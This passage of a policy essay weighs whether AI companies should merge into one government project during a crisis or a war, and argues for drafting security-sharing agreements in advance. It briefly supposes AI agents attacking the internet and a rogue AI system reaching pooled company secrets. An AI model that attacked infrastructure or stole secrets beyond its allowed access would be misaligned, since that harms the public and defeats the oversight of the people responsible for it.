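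A merger might also be the wrong response to the crisis. If AI agents were attacking the internet, the companies would need to stop them, repair the damage and find out what had gone wrong. They would have to share security information and perhaps suspend some training runs, but they wouldn't have to share their best training methods. A merged project would also put several companies' secrets in one place, where a spy or a rogue AI system could reach them all.

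The case for a merger is stronger in wartime, when the government might want more capable AI above all else. Even then, the government could order that AI from several companies under priority contracts, and the Defense Department has already connected seven companies to its classified networks. The companies would give up the year or so of progress that merging might bring, but the country would not depend on a single method. The Manhattan Project avoided that risk by building several kinds of plant.

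There would be little time to negotiate once a crisis had begun. In 2025 the President ordered the Department of Energy to seek voluntary agreements on nuclear fuel, and officials were still revising the terms in April 2026. AI companies and the government could draft an agreement on sharing security warnings now, before it is urgently needed. For a merger, they would also have to settle who owned the weights, how to divide the profits and who commanded the project, while each company's lawyers were defending it against claims by its own subscribers.
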